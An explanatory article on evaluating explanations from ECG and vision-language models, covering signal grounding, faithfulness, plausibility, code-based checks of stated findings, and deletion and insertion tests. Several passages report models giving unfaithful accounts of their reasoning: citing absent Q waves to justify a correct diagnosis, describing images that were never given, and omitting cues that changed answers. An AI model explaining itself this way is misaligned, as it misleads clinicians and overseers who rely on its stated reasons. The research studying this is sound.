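# Evaluating whether model explanations are grounded in the input and follow domain logic

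## What an explanation claims and what can be checked

Many machine-learning models give reasons along with their answers, and one branch of explainable-AI research evaluates those reasons. Much of the work concerns medicine, where a doctor may have to act on the answer. For example, a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) might justify a diagnosis with the sentence "The RR intervals are irregularly irregular, which implies Atrial Fibrillation." The RR interval is the time from one heartbeat to the next, and atrial fibrillation is a common rhythm disorder in which the heart's upper chambers fire without coordination.

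*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) uses that sentence as its worked example. The sentence raises three questions: whether the intervals in this recording are irregular, whether their irregularity influenced the model's answer, and whether irregularity supports the diagnosis.

A reader can check whether the intervals are irregular by measuring the tracing with a ruler, and can look up what irregularity indicates in a cardiology textbook. Xu and colleagues score these two things separately, as Perception and Deduction. Neither check shows whether the irregularity influenced the model's prediction. The model could have predicted atrial fibrillation from something else and then produced an explanation that was true and medically sound. Testing for influence requires experiments on the model.

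### Reading an ECG

Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on the tracing. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the atria (the upper chambers) activate. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, follows as the ventricles (the lower chambers) activate. Its peak is the R wave, and a dip just before it is a Q wave. The ST segment, normally level, then runs to the start of the T wave, which appears as the ventricles recover electrically.

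Most findings in an ECG report concern the shape or height of one of these parts, or a time interval. The RR interval runs from one R peak to the next. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds. The QRS duration is normally 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults, and cardiologists call a longer one wide.

A standard ECG has twelve leads, each showing the same heartbeat from a different direction. Six are limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six are precordial leads across the chest (V1 to V6). A description of a finding therefore often has to include the lead, as in "ST elevation in V1". A model receives a ten-second recording at 500 samples per second as a 12 by 5,000 grid of numbers.

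A diagnosis of atrial fibrillation requires two signs on the ECG. *Prevalence of atrial fibrillation*, a Swiss population study, counted a recording as atrial fibrillation when the RR intervals were irregular and there were no discernible, distinct P waves. Irregularity alone is not enough, because the study's description of typical atrial flutter, a related disorder with saw-tooth waves between the beats, also includes a variable ventricular rate. According to *Statistical and Diagnostic Properties of pRRx Parameters in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, the arrhythmia must also fill an entire 12-lead recording of at least 8 to 10 seconds, or last at least 30 seconds on a single strip. Irregular intervals are therefore good evidence for atrial fibrillation, but "implies" in the opening example is too strong.

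### Heatmaps and written reasons

Explanations of ECG models come in two main forms. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it influenced the prediction. The scores can be coloured onto the tracing to make a heatmap. Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, computed a score for every sample of the signals that a pre-trained network classified, then averaged the scores over diagnoses, leads and beats. Visible P waves received clearly negative scores for atrial fibrillation, meaning they counted against the diagnosis, as they would for a cardiologist. Feature attribution suits ECGs because, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) points out, doctors usually read an abnormality from one specific area of the tracing.

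A heatmap contains no words, though. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on models that process language, describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision. Since these claims are only about influence, the viewer supplies the finding and the medical inference.

*Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* reports heatmaps that highlight where the P wave was missing or flattened and where the beat-to-beat timing varied, and takes this as confirmation that the network concentrates on the signal components experts use. That may be true, but a highlight just before the QRS complex would look much the same if the network were responding to noise there. Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, got similarly reassuring maps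 from their own atrial fibrillation detector but treated them only as descriptive. They then blanked out parts of the recording to see what the detector's output depended on.

The other form is written reasoning, often a chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes before or with its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) groups chain of thought with two other kinds of "self-explanation": lists of the input words that supposedly mattered most, and statements of what would have changed the answer. A list of important words looks like a feature attribution, but when the language model writes the list itself, nothing guarantees that the list is connected to the computation that produced the answer.

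Written reasons have one big advantage over heatmaps. They state the finding and the inference in words anyone can check, but they only imply what influenced the model. For example, "the intervals are irregular, so this is atrial fibrillation" suggests that the irregularity influenced the model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) bases its definition of faithfulness on this implication, comparing the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were.

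### Grounding, faithfulness and domain validity

A stated finding has *signal grounding* when it is true of the input. This depends only on the finding and the recording, not on the model, so even a finding copied from another patient's report would be grounded if it matched the recording.

An explanation has *faithfulness* when it reports what influenced the model's output. It can be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the output or by citing something that didn't. Matton found explanations that hid the influence of bias on a social-bias task, and explanations that made misleading claims about which pieces of evidence had influenced the answers to medical questions.

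Early AI systems drew inferences over symbols that people could read, and the trace of those inference steps became the basis for explanation (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017, *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*). *WaSP-ECG* (Brisk, Bond and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a similar approach with an atrial fibrillation detector. A neural network labels the waves on an ECG image, and a fixed rule then returns atrial fibrillation if too few QRS complexes have a P wave before them and the spread of the RR intervals exceeds a threshold. The decision rule is itself the explanation, although the network can still label a wave wrongly. The detector performed worse than networks that go straight from recording to diagnosis, whose reasons are hard to determine.

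The step from findings to conclusion has *domain validity* when it follows reasoning accepted in the field. This is stricter than logical consistency. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) scored explanations for factuality (whether they were correctly grounded in the input) and consistency (whether they entailed the prediction). The language models it examined tended to produce consistent explanations that might not be grounded. A consistent explanation can also rely on a rule that no cardiologist would recognise. For example, "The T waves are upright, upright T waves mean atrial fibrillation, so this is atrial fibrillation" is consistent, but its rule is medically wrong.

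Domain validity also presupposes that the field has agreed on criteria. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists reduced ejection fraction (a weakly pumping heart) and mortality risk among the things networks now predict from ECGs, although doctors do not traditionally diagnose them that way. There may be no accepted criteria for judging explanations of these predictions, in which case only grounding and faithfulness can be checked.

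### Convincing explanations

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is grounded or faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper largely to stop researchers from confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and believes it shows how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

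Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human ratings of explanations to test faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to judge whether the explanation matches it, so their ratings measure plausibility. They also advise against using human-provided reference answers. An explanation of a wrong prediction should reproduce the model's wrong reasoning, and comparing it with what the model should have done penalises it for that.

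They also argue that an explanation can help people do their jobs without being faithful. In their invented example, a text classifier comes with a heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the maps with real words more convincing, so they trust the classifier more when it is right and perform better. The maps are useful even though they have nothing to do with how the classifier decides.

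Agarwal and colleagues extend the argument to large language models and add a stronger claim. They argue that training on huge amounts of human text and on human feedback makes these models very good at writing convincing explanations, and that the push for plausibility may reduce faithfulness. The evidence for such a trade-off looks weak. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and a faithfulness score based on activation patching, a technique that swaps internal values between runs of a model to see which ones the output depends on. Larger models tended to write better explanations. The sample was small, plausibility was rated by GPT-4o rather than by people, and a trend across models does little to show whether a particular explanation is faithful. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that improving one property worsens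 the other. Even without a trade-off, an explanation can have one property and lack the other, so a test of plausibility does not test faithfulness.

### How the properties combine

A finding can be present in the input and medically relevant without the model using it, so checking for both cannot establish that it did. Brisk and colleagues describe an example from their group's earlier work. Saliency maps (a kind of heatmap) appeared to show that a network was using the ST segment, where a cardiologist would look, to diagnose acute myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It later emerged that the network was not using the ST segment, and Brisk and colleagues call the maps "false reassurance".

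*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a different kind of failure. Relevance scores for each time point in a sample heartbeat suggested that an ECG classifier depended on the QRS complex. When the researchers converted the scores from time to frequency, the mean of the signal had the highest relevance in 44.3% of the test samples. The mean is present in the recording, and the network seems to have used it, but cardiologists don't diagnose from average voltage. The paper calls this a Clever Hans strategy, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

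An explanation can also cite findings that are not in the recording. Xu and colleagues show a case in which Claude Opus 4.5, working from a plotted ECG, correctly diagnosed myocardial infarction (a heart attack) and cited deep QS complexes and deep Q waves. Both are recognised signs of infarction, but neither was in the signal. The text gave the diagnosis before the reasons, so they suspect that the model settled on the label and then generated a justification to fit. That is a reasonable guess, but the order of the sentences doesn't establish what the diagnosis depended on.

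The table compares these cases with some others. Its "yes" and "no" entries are shorthand, particularly for influence, which Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should measure by degree.

| Is the finding present? | Did it influence the answer? | Would it support the diagnosis? | ECG example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Missing P waves, cited for atrial fibrillation. Blanking out the P-wave interval badly damaged the performance of Mishra and colleagues' detector. |
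| Yes | No | Yes | An abnormal ST segment, cited for ischaemia, when the network does not use that segment (the pattern Brisk and colleagues describe). |
| Yes | Yes | No | The mean voltage of the recording, on which the Clever Hans classifier relied. |
| Yes | Hardly | No | A normal T wave, if someone cited it for atrial fibrillation. Blanking out T waves made little difference to Mishra and colleagues' detector. |
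| No | Yes | Yes | A hypothetical misreading: muscle noise hides the P waves, and the model treats them as absent and returns atrial fibrillation. |
| No | Probably not | Yes | The deep Q waves that Claude Opus 4.5 cited for infarction. |

Anyone who checked only the tracing and the textbook would score the hypothetical misreading and the Claude case the same, but the two need different remedies. A model that misreads noise needs better signal processing. If the justification comes after the answer, better signal processing could make the cited findings true without changing what the answer is based on.

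The table covers only findings that an explanation offers as reasons, so it omits inferences that the model fails to make. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, OpenTSLM, a language model for medical text and time series, correctly reported inverted T waves but failed to connect them, together with a high QRS voltage, to left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber.

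### What a correct answer leaves open

Counting correct answers is the easiest way to evaluate a model, but a correct answer doesn't show that the reasons given for it are sound. The clearest evidence of this comes from experiments that remove the input. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* benchmark. Clinicians had agreed that each question required its image, and the researchers had checked that the wording gave no clues. Without the images, models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, except for GPT-4o, which scored 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer.

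*MIRAGE* (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale with frontier models from early 2026. For every pairing of model and benchmark, the model's accuracy without the image was greater than the accuracy gained by adding it. The models also confidently described images that did not exist, including details such as number plates and expiry dates.

When a model is given no image, any finding it reports about the image is ungrounded, and nothing in the image can have influenced its answer. The answer is still sometimes right, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the findings cited for it are grounded or influenced it. These experiments didn't use ECG signals, and a model that can answer without an image might still use one when it has it, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens with correct ECG diagnoses.

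A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee that the explanation follows domain logic. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "expert alignment" for the degree to which an explanation's claims match what experts consider relevant, and illustrates it with two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress. The other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard set of inflammation criteria.

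*The Unreliability of Explanations* found that predictions were wrong more often when their explanations were unreliable, so an unreliable explanation is some reason to doubt the answer. But this was a tendency over many cases, in 2022 language models working on text. A wrong answer also does not show that every part of its explanation failed. For example, a model can measure the RR intervals correctly, base its answer on them, and still return atrial fibrillation for a patient who has flutter.

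## Checking stated findings against the recorded signal

A cardiologist could check by hand whether the findings in a few dozen explanations match the recorded signal, but comparing several models on hundreds of recordings requires a faster method. Xu and colleagues built one as the Perception half of their evaluation framework, ECG_ReasonEval. A language model extracts the findings from an explanation and writes a short program that tests each one against the recording.

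### From a sentence to a measurement

The process relies on segmentation (or delineation), in which an algorithm marks where each P wave, QRS complex and T wave begins and ends. Those marks yield measurements for each lead, including the average PR interval, QRS duration and heart rate, the wave heights, the height of the ST segment relative to the baseline, and every RR interval.

The language model lists every specific, checkable finding in the explanation, along with the exact words it came from. It is instructed to skip anything about pacemakers, remarks too general to test (such as "Artifact is present"), and the names of diagnoses, which belong to Deduction.

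The language model then writes a Python function that returns true or false for each finding. In the example in Xu and colleagues' prompt, an explanation mentions a heart rate above 100 beats per minute, and the code compares the average heart rate in lead II with 100. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. It can also skip a claim as too abstract to check, for instance because checking it would require the patient's history. The code has to follow the explanation literally, so if an explanation mentions only a wide QRS complex, the code may not add tests for other signs of the same disease.

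The big advantage of this design is that people can read the code. Someone who disagrees with a verdict can find the line responsible and argue about the number in it. That is much harder with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output directly.

The translation into code can still go wrong. In the atrial fibrillation example, the code must test whether the rhythm is "irregularly irregular". Suppose five consecutive RR intervals last 620, 910, 740, 1,050 and 680 milliseconds. Their mean is 800 and their standard deviation is 158, so a program that tests the spread of the intervals would probably return true. But intervals that alternate between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds have a larger standard deviation, 200, and they follow a simple repeating pattern, which "irregularly irregular" rules out. The code needs a second test to tell these recordings apart, and the language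 model may not include one.

### Two ways of counting

Xu and colleagues summarise the results in two ways. *Global Accuracy* is the fraction of findings that passed, pooled across all explanations. *Accuracy@Threshold* is the fraction of explanations in which the share of findings that passed meets a set threshold. At a threshold of 100%, an explanation counts only if every finding in it passed.

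Suppose one explanation contains a single finding, which passes, and another contains nine, of which five pass. Global Accuracy is then 6 out of 10. Accuracy@Threshold is 1 out of 2 at the 100% threshold and 2 out of 2 at the 50% threshold.

The strict threshold penalises longer explanations, even if each extra finding is as reliable as the rest. If each finding passes independently with probability p, all n findings in an explanation pass with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.83, that probability is 57% for three findings and 33% for six.

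Strict scoring can be justified because a doctor might act on the one false finding among six. But if two models write explanations of different lengths, their strict scores are hard to compare without knowing how many findings each model stated.

### Validation on cardiologists' notes

Xu and colleagues tested the pipeline on 1,000 notes from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection of hospital ECGs. Cardiologists had written the notes about the same recordings, so most of the findings should have passed. The pipeline verified 83.0% of the findings, and every finding in 66.9% of the notes.

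These two numbers are consistent if a typical note contained about two findings, since 0.83² is 0.69. Longer notes could produce the same result if failures cluster, which seems likely because one badly segmented recording can spoil several findings at once.

A pipeline that accepted almost any claim would also score well on accurate notes. Xu and colleagues therefore reversed the descriptors, turning "wide" into "narrow", "elevation" into "depression" and "upright" into "inverted", and swapped the names of rhythms. The score fell to 0.124, far below either of the original figures, so the code responds to the findings stated in the text. But the reversed claims are gross errors, and the test shows little about how the pipeline handles subtler ones, such as the right abnormality in the wrong lead.

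Physicians then reviewed the failures. They attributed 63% to segmentation errors, where the algorithm had marked the waves wrongly but the finding may well have been right. In another 17%, they agreed with the code rather than the cardiologist's note.

This is why 0.669 can't be read as the rate at which cardiologists describe ECGs correctly. About 33% of the notes failed the strict test. If the review's percentages hold for those notes, segmentation errors account for roughly 21 percentage points of that and wrong notes for fewer than 6, so most of the shortfall seems to come from how the notes were checked. Perfect segmentation might then have raised the score to about 0.88, though this is a rough estimate because a note can fail for more than one reason.

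Even the 17% figure is less certain than it looks. One of the flagged notes reported a short PR interval, but the reviewer said the interval looked normal, a disagreement that a measurement could settle. Another reported flattened ST segments in the limb leads and slight sagging in leads V4 to V6. The reviewer attributed the limb-lead changes to artifact but said the changes in V5 and V6 could be either mentioned or left out. This is at least partly a disagreement between two experts, and it doesn't establish that the first was wrong.

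The review also covered only failures, so it doesn't count false findings that passed. Bad segmentation can also let false findings pass. If noise hides the P waves and the algorithm marks none, code that tests for "absent P waves" will return true.

### Better segmentation

Xu and colleagues cite *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in ECG Delineation* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2025) as the source of their segmentation tool. Park and colleagues say that a shortage of public datasets with annotated waves has held the field back. Annotation is slow because someone has to mark the wave boundaries by hand.

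ECG delineation still has a lot of room for improvement. In *Decoder Design Matters for ECG Delineation*, Scharpf, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a new network on the same benchmark. The benchmark uses mean intersection over union to measure how well the predicted waves overlap the annotated ones. For each type of wave, and for the background between waves, this metric divides the number of samples that have the label in both the prediction and the annotation by the number that have it in at least one of them, then averages the results. On a test set combining four datasets, the new network scored 82.6%, against 74.5% for the best of the benchmark's own methods.

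Most of the gain seems to have come from replacing the decoder, which turns compressed features into a label for every sample. In a test on one dataset with few labels, the new decoder alone raised the score from 67.3% to 81.8%. Enlarging the old decoder to the same size made no difference.

Scharpf and colleagues did not rerun the Perception checks with their network, so we don't know how many of the 63% it would fix. Overlap can also be high even when an error changes a finding. If a QRS complex lasts 112 milliseconds and the algorithm marks it as 122, the overlap for that complex is still 92%, but "QRS of at least 120 milliseconds" changes from false to true.

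### Claims that resist a yes or no

Vague claims would remain a problem even with better segmentation. Even published criteria use different thresholds for "wide". Among the reference entries that Xu and colleagues collected for Deduction, the threshold for a wide QRS complex is 120 milliseconds in one entry for complete right bundle branch block (a delay in the signal to the right ventricle), but 110 or even 100 milliseconds in entries for the incomplete form. Whether a complex of 105 milliseconds counts as wide therefore depends on the threshold the language model puts in the code.

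Words such as "slight", "minor" and "borderline" are harder to check. The cardiologists' notes contain many of them, including "Minor ST-T wave abnormalities" and "Borderline low voltage". The code has to assign a number to each one, or the pipeline has to drop the claim. Dropping vague claims is reasonable, but it lets a model improve its score without reading the signal more accurately. A model that writes "there are some nonspecific changes" instead of naming a change and a lead makes fewer claims that could turn out false.

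A precise threshold also causes problems when a measurement falls very close to it. Suppose an explanation calls a QRS complex prolonged because it lasts at least 120 milliseconds. If the code measures 119 milliseconds, it returns false, just as it would for 80.

*Deep learning based ECG segmentation for delineation of diverse arrhythmias* (2023) shows roughly how much such measurements vary. As a quality check, the study compared the wave boundaries that annotators had marked in leads I and II. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.4 milliseconds for the start of the QRS complex and 3.2 milliseconds for its end. If those differences are independent, the difference in QRS duration between the two leads has a standard deviation of about 4 milliseconds. The figure for the PR interval is nearly 8 milliseconds because the start of a P wave is harder to place.

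Sampling adds to this uncertainty. The models that Scharpf and colleagues tested work at 250 samples per second, so each boundary can only be placed in steps of 4 milliseconds. Averaging over many beats reduces random error, but it doesn't correct an algorithm that consistently marks the end of the QRS complex too late. For a measurement of 119 milliseconds, a third verdict of "too close to call" would be more accurate than true or false.

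Other claims depend on information that is not in the recording. "Within normal limits" can't be checked without knowing the patient's age, and Xu and colleagues list it among the cases where the code may have been wrong. One of their example notes calls the current rhythm "more irregular", which compares it with an earlier ECG. The same note suggests that digitalis, a heart drug, may explain some of the changes, but no measurement of the tracing can confirm that the patient was taking it. A cardiologist might be right about all of this, so it is fairer to mark such claims "unverifiable" than "false", which would penalise people for using what they know about the patient.

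### How four models scored

Xu and colleagues applied the checks to four models from late 2025 and early 2026. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med are open medical models with components built to take in ECG signals. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose models. Claude received each recording either as raw numbers or as a plot, and Gemini received only plots.

One of the four tasks was to diagnose 800 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG, covering eight conditions. The other three came from ECG-QA, a set of questions about ECGs, and concerned diagnoses, rhythms and wave shapes. In each cell below, the first number is Global Accuracy and the second is the fraction of explanations in which every finding passed.

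| Model and input | MIMIC-IV-ECG | ECG-QA diagnosis | ECG-QA rhythm | ECG-QA form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.62 / 0.07 | 0.56 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.30 |
| QoQ-Med | 0.47 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.59 / 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 0.66 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.02 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.59 / 0.05 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.06 |
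| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.16 | 0.66 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.16 |

Gemini was the most consistent. The specialised models each had the highest strict score on one task, OpenTSLM on form (0.30) and QoQ-Med on rhythm (0.25), but did badly on other tasks.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no model approaches the perception of a physician, using the scores of the cardiologists' notes as the standard. The gap is large on the strict measure, with 0.669 for the notes and 0.30 for the best model result, and much smaller on Global Accuracy, with 0.830 against 0.69. The notes score higher on both measures, and I see no reason to doubt that the cardiologists did better, but the strict measure probably exaggerates the gap if the models wrote longer explanations than the cardiologists did. A model as reliable as the cardiologists on each finding would score only about 0.33 on the strict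 measure if it always stated six findings.

On the form task, OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med had almost the same Global Accuracy, 0.60 and 0.59, but their strict scores were 0.30 and 0.03. If the findings were independent, this tenfold difference would arise with OpenTSLM typically stating two or three and QoQ-Med six or seven. The number of findings may not account for the whole difference, but the strict scores alone don't show that OpenTSLM read the waves better.

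The pipeline failed a third of the cardiologists' notes, mostly because of segmentation problems, and it must have rejected some of the models' true statements too. A low strict score therefore doesn't mean that nearly every explanation contained an invented finding.

The check is also biased in the other direction, because some findings are true of most recordings. A model could write "the P waves are upright and the QRS complexes are narrow" without looking at the recording and often be right. Reversing the descriptors doesn't measure this bias, but scoring each explanation against a different patient's recording would, because any finding that still passed could have been written without the patient's own ECG.

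### Findings left out

Perception scores only the findings that an explanation states. If a recording shows atrial fibrillation and an old heart attack, an explanation that mentions only the irregular RR intervals can score 100%. Perception therefore measures precision (the share of stated findings that are true) and not recall (the share of findings in the recording that the explanation states). Together with the strict threshold, this favours a model that states only one safe finding.

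Some other evaluations do reward coverage. *ECG-R1* (2026), which presents a language model for interpreting ECGs, uses a grading rubric that includes a score for "grounded" understanding. An interpretation scores 100 if it cites findings comprehensively, links them to diagnoses and covers all the relevant features, and 0 if it refers to no specific waveforms. The rubric's wording rewards references to real ECG features, such as the PR interval, over generic terms, but it doesn't require the grader to measure whether the PR interval is what the model claims. Under that wording, a thorough and confident description of a different patient's ECG could score well, even though it could score badly on Perception.

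Measuring recall properly requires a list of what the model should have found. Code could use the segmentation to build part of this list by flagging every interval outside its normal range, then check whether the explanation mentions each one. Deciding which omissions matter is harder, because a good explanation of atrial fibrillation doesn't need to mention a normal T wave. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by including a question about each finding that a diagnosis requires, so the model can't omit any of them.

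### The same idea for images

An ECG is unusual because a program can measure most of what an explanation of it describes. Photographs and diagrams have no comparable list of measurements, so checks on their explanations tend to depend on another model's interpretation of the image.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, developed a check of this kind for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The check measures grounding, which they call "visual faithfulness". A judge model first writes a detailed description of the image. It then splits the chain of thought into steps and labels each one as perception (reading something from the image) or reasoning (working with facts already stated). It evaluates only the perception steps. The Unfaithful Perception Rate is the share of perception steps that misdescribe the image.

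Separating the steps matters because a reasoning step such as "so the total is 12" doesn't describe the image. A judge that marked it as ungrounded would be treating an arithmetic error as a misreading of the image. Xu and colleagues similarly leave diagnoses out of Perception.

The judge is the weak point. Uppaal and colleagues compared several judges with two human annotators, both of whom co-wrote the paper, on 300 chains of thought. For the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, the number of perception steps counted in each chain had a correlation of 0.93 with the human counts, but the correlation for unfaithful perception steps was only 0.69. On the science questions alone, the correlation for unfaithful steps was 0.56, below the paper's acceptable level of 0.6. Because the comparison used counts, a judge and a human who each flagged one step in a chain would agree perfectly even if they had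 flagged different steps.

Measured with that judge, ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, misdescribed the image in 8.4% of its perception steps on one benchmark, 13.4% on another and 22.0% on a third. It answered only 35% of the questions correctly on the benchmark with the lowest error rate, so accurate descriptions did not guarantee correct answers. Comparing these percentages with the ECG results, which look worse, means little because the tasks are very different and the two checkers make very different mistakes.

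Uppaal and colleagues also used the check to correct explanations as a model wrote them. A second judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looked for the first misdescription and had the model rewrite that step, up to three times. ThinkLite-VL's rate on the first benchmark fell from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%.

The rise in accuracy is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the judge, although another model, OpenVLThinker, lost three points. The fall in misdescriptions is less convincing because one Claude model selected the steps to rewrite and a closely related one graded the result. The selector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 97.8% for finding unfaithful steps when measured against the grader's labels, while each judge had a correlation of less than 0.7 with the humans. Those are different statistics, but they suggest that the two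 judges share mistakes. If so, some of the rewriting would have removed what the judges flag and left errors that neither detects.

Measuring an ECG with code avoids this problem, because the segmentation algorithm and the model under test share no training that would make them misread a tracing in the same way. The language model that writes the code could still make the same mistake as the model it is checking, for instance about what counts as a wide QRS complex, but a cardiologist could find that mistake in the code.

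### A finding can be present and unused

Even with flawless segmentation and agreed thresholds, a perfect Perception score would show only that all the stated findings about the recording were true, not that the model had used any of them.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) show the difference with an experiment on images. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, about the colours of polygons, and it chose the right option in 50 of 100 scenes. When they added marks endorsing the right option, without changing the polygons, it chose correctly in 91. An explanation that gives the polygon's true colour is grounded with or without the marks, but in about 40 of the scenes the model seems to have needed the marks to identify that colour.

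The explanations do not reliably show when this happens. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also took 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly and added marks endorsing a wrong option. The model switched to the wrong option in 44 of them, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. The researchers could detect the marks' influence only because they had asked the model the same question with and without the marks.

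## Testing which input features the prediction depends on

The with-and-without comparison that Rahimiakbar and colleagues made can also test a feature attribution. If a heatmap ranks part of an ECG as important, a researcher can remove that part, run the model again and see how far the prediction moves. The method also works for a written reason, as long as someone can turn the reason into a change to the recording. (Altering the reasoning text itself is a different test.)

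### Removing features, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text, proposed two scores. Let x be the full input, r the features that the explanation cites, and y the class that the model predicted from x. Then:

- comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without r)
- sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|r)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the cited features should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because a value near zero means that the cited features alone produce almost the same prediction.

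Suppose a model gives a recording a 0.92 probability of atrial fibrillation, and the explanation cites irregular RR intervals. A researcher shifts the beats so that every interval is equal, and the probability falls to 0.35. She then tests an input that keeps only the original timing of the beats, and the probability is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so the model depended heavily on the rhythm. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the rhythm alone was nearly enough to produce the prediction.

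Both scores are needed because a model can reach the same answer from different features. A second model might return atrial fibrillation if it detects either irregular intervals or missing P waves. Making the rhythm regular might then lower its probability only from 0.92 to 0.90. Comprehensiveness would be 0.02, although the irregular rhythm alone would have produced the diagnosis.

An explanation could also get excellent scores on both measures by citing the whole recording, since removing everything would destroy the prediction and keeping everything would preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix how much of the input counts as cited. One version takes as many words as human annotators marked on average, and another averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score a random ordering, because some models lose confidence whichever words are removed.

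Keeping "only the rhythm" in the atrial fibrillation example is harder than described, because the researcher has to put something between the QRS complexes. If she draws a flat line, the recording has no P waves, and their absence is itself a sign of atrial fibrillation, so some of the 0.88 may come from the flat line. If she pastes in a normal beat, she adds P waves that count against the diagnosis.

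Findings about something missing are even harder to test. If an explanation cites absent P waves, blanking out the P-wave interval doesn't test it, because the P waves are still absent afterwards. She would have to add P waves and see whether the probability fell.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A heatmap ranks every sample of a recording, and a single cut-off ignores most of that ranking. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two curves that use the whole ranking. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from an image, starting with the most important, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability drop quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred image and add the most important pixels first, so a good ranking gives a large area.

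*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats deletion in this order as a test of correctness and insertion as a test of completeness. The two tests correspond roughly to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively.

*Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* applies deletion and insertion tests to an ECG classifier. Removing the top-ranked 20% of features reduced the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking. The area under the insertion curve was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for random. The random comparison is necessary because an attribution method can do worse than chance. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than a random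 ordering.

Areas under the curve are hard to compare across papers. A smaller deletion area is better in *RISE*, which plots the prediction's probability, but a larger one is better in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which plots how often the prediction flips.

Some newer attribution methods directly optimise the scores used to evaluate them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) makes the deletion and insertion scores differentiable so that a network can learn to produce heatmaps that score well. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) likewise optimises the area under the curves. This is reasonable if the curves measure faithfulness well, but a high score from such a method isn't independent evidence that they do.

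### When the model has never seen anything like the edited input

A model may change its answer after an edit because the edit removed information it was using or because the edited input is unlike anything in its training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that if the first pixels added to a plain background happen to form an oval, a classifier may label the image a balloon. On an ECG, setting a QRS complex to zero leaves a long flat stretch that a model could misclassify as a pause in the heartbeat.

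Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a model can lose because edited inputs look unlike its training data, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant. The same architecture reached 63.53% when they trained it on images edited this way. The edited images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original model failed mainly because they were unlike the images it was trained on.

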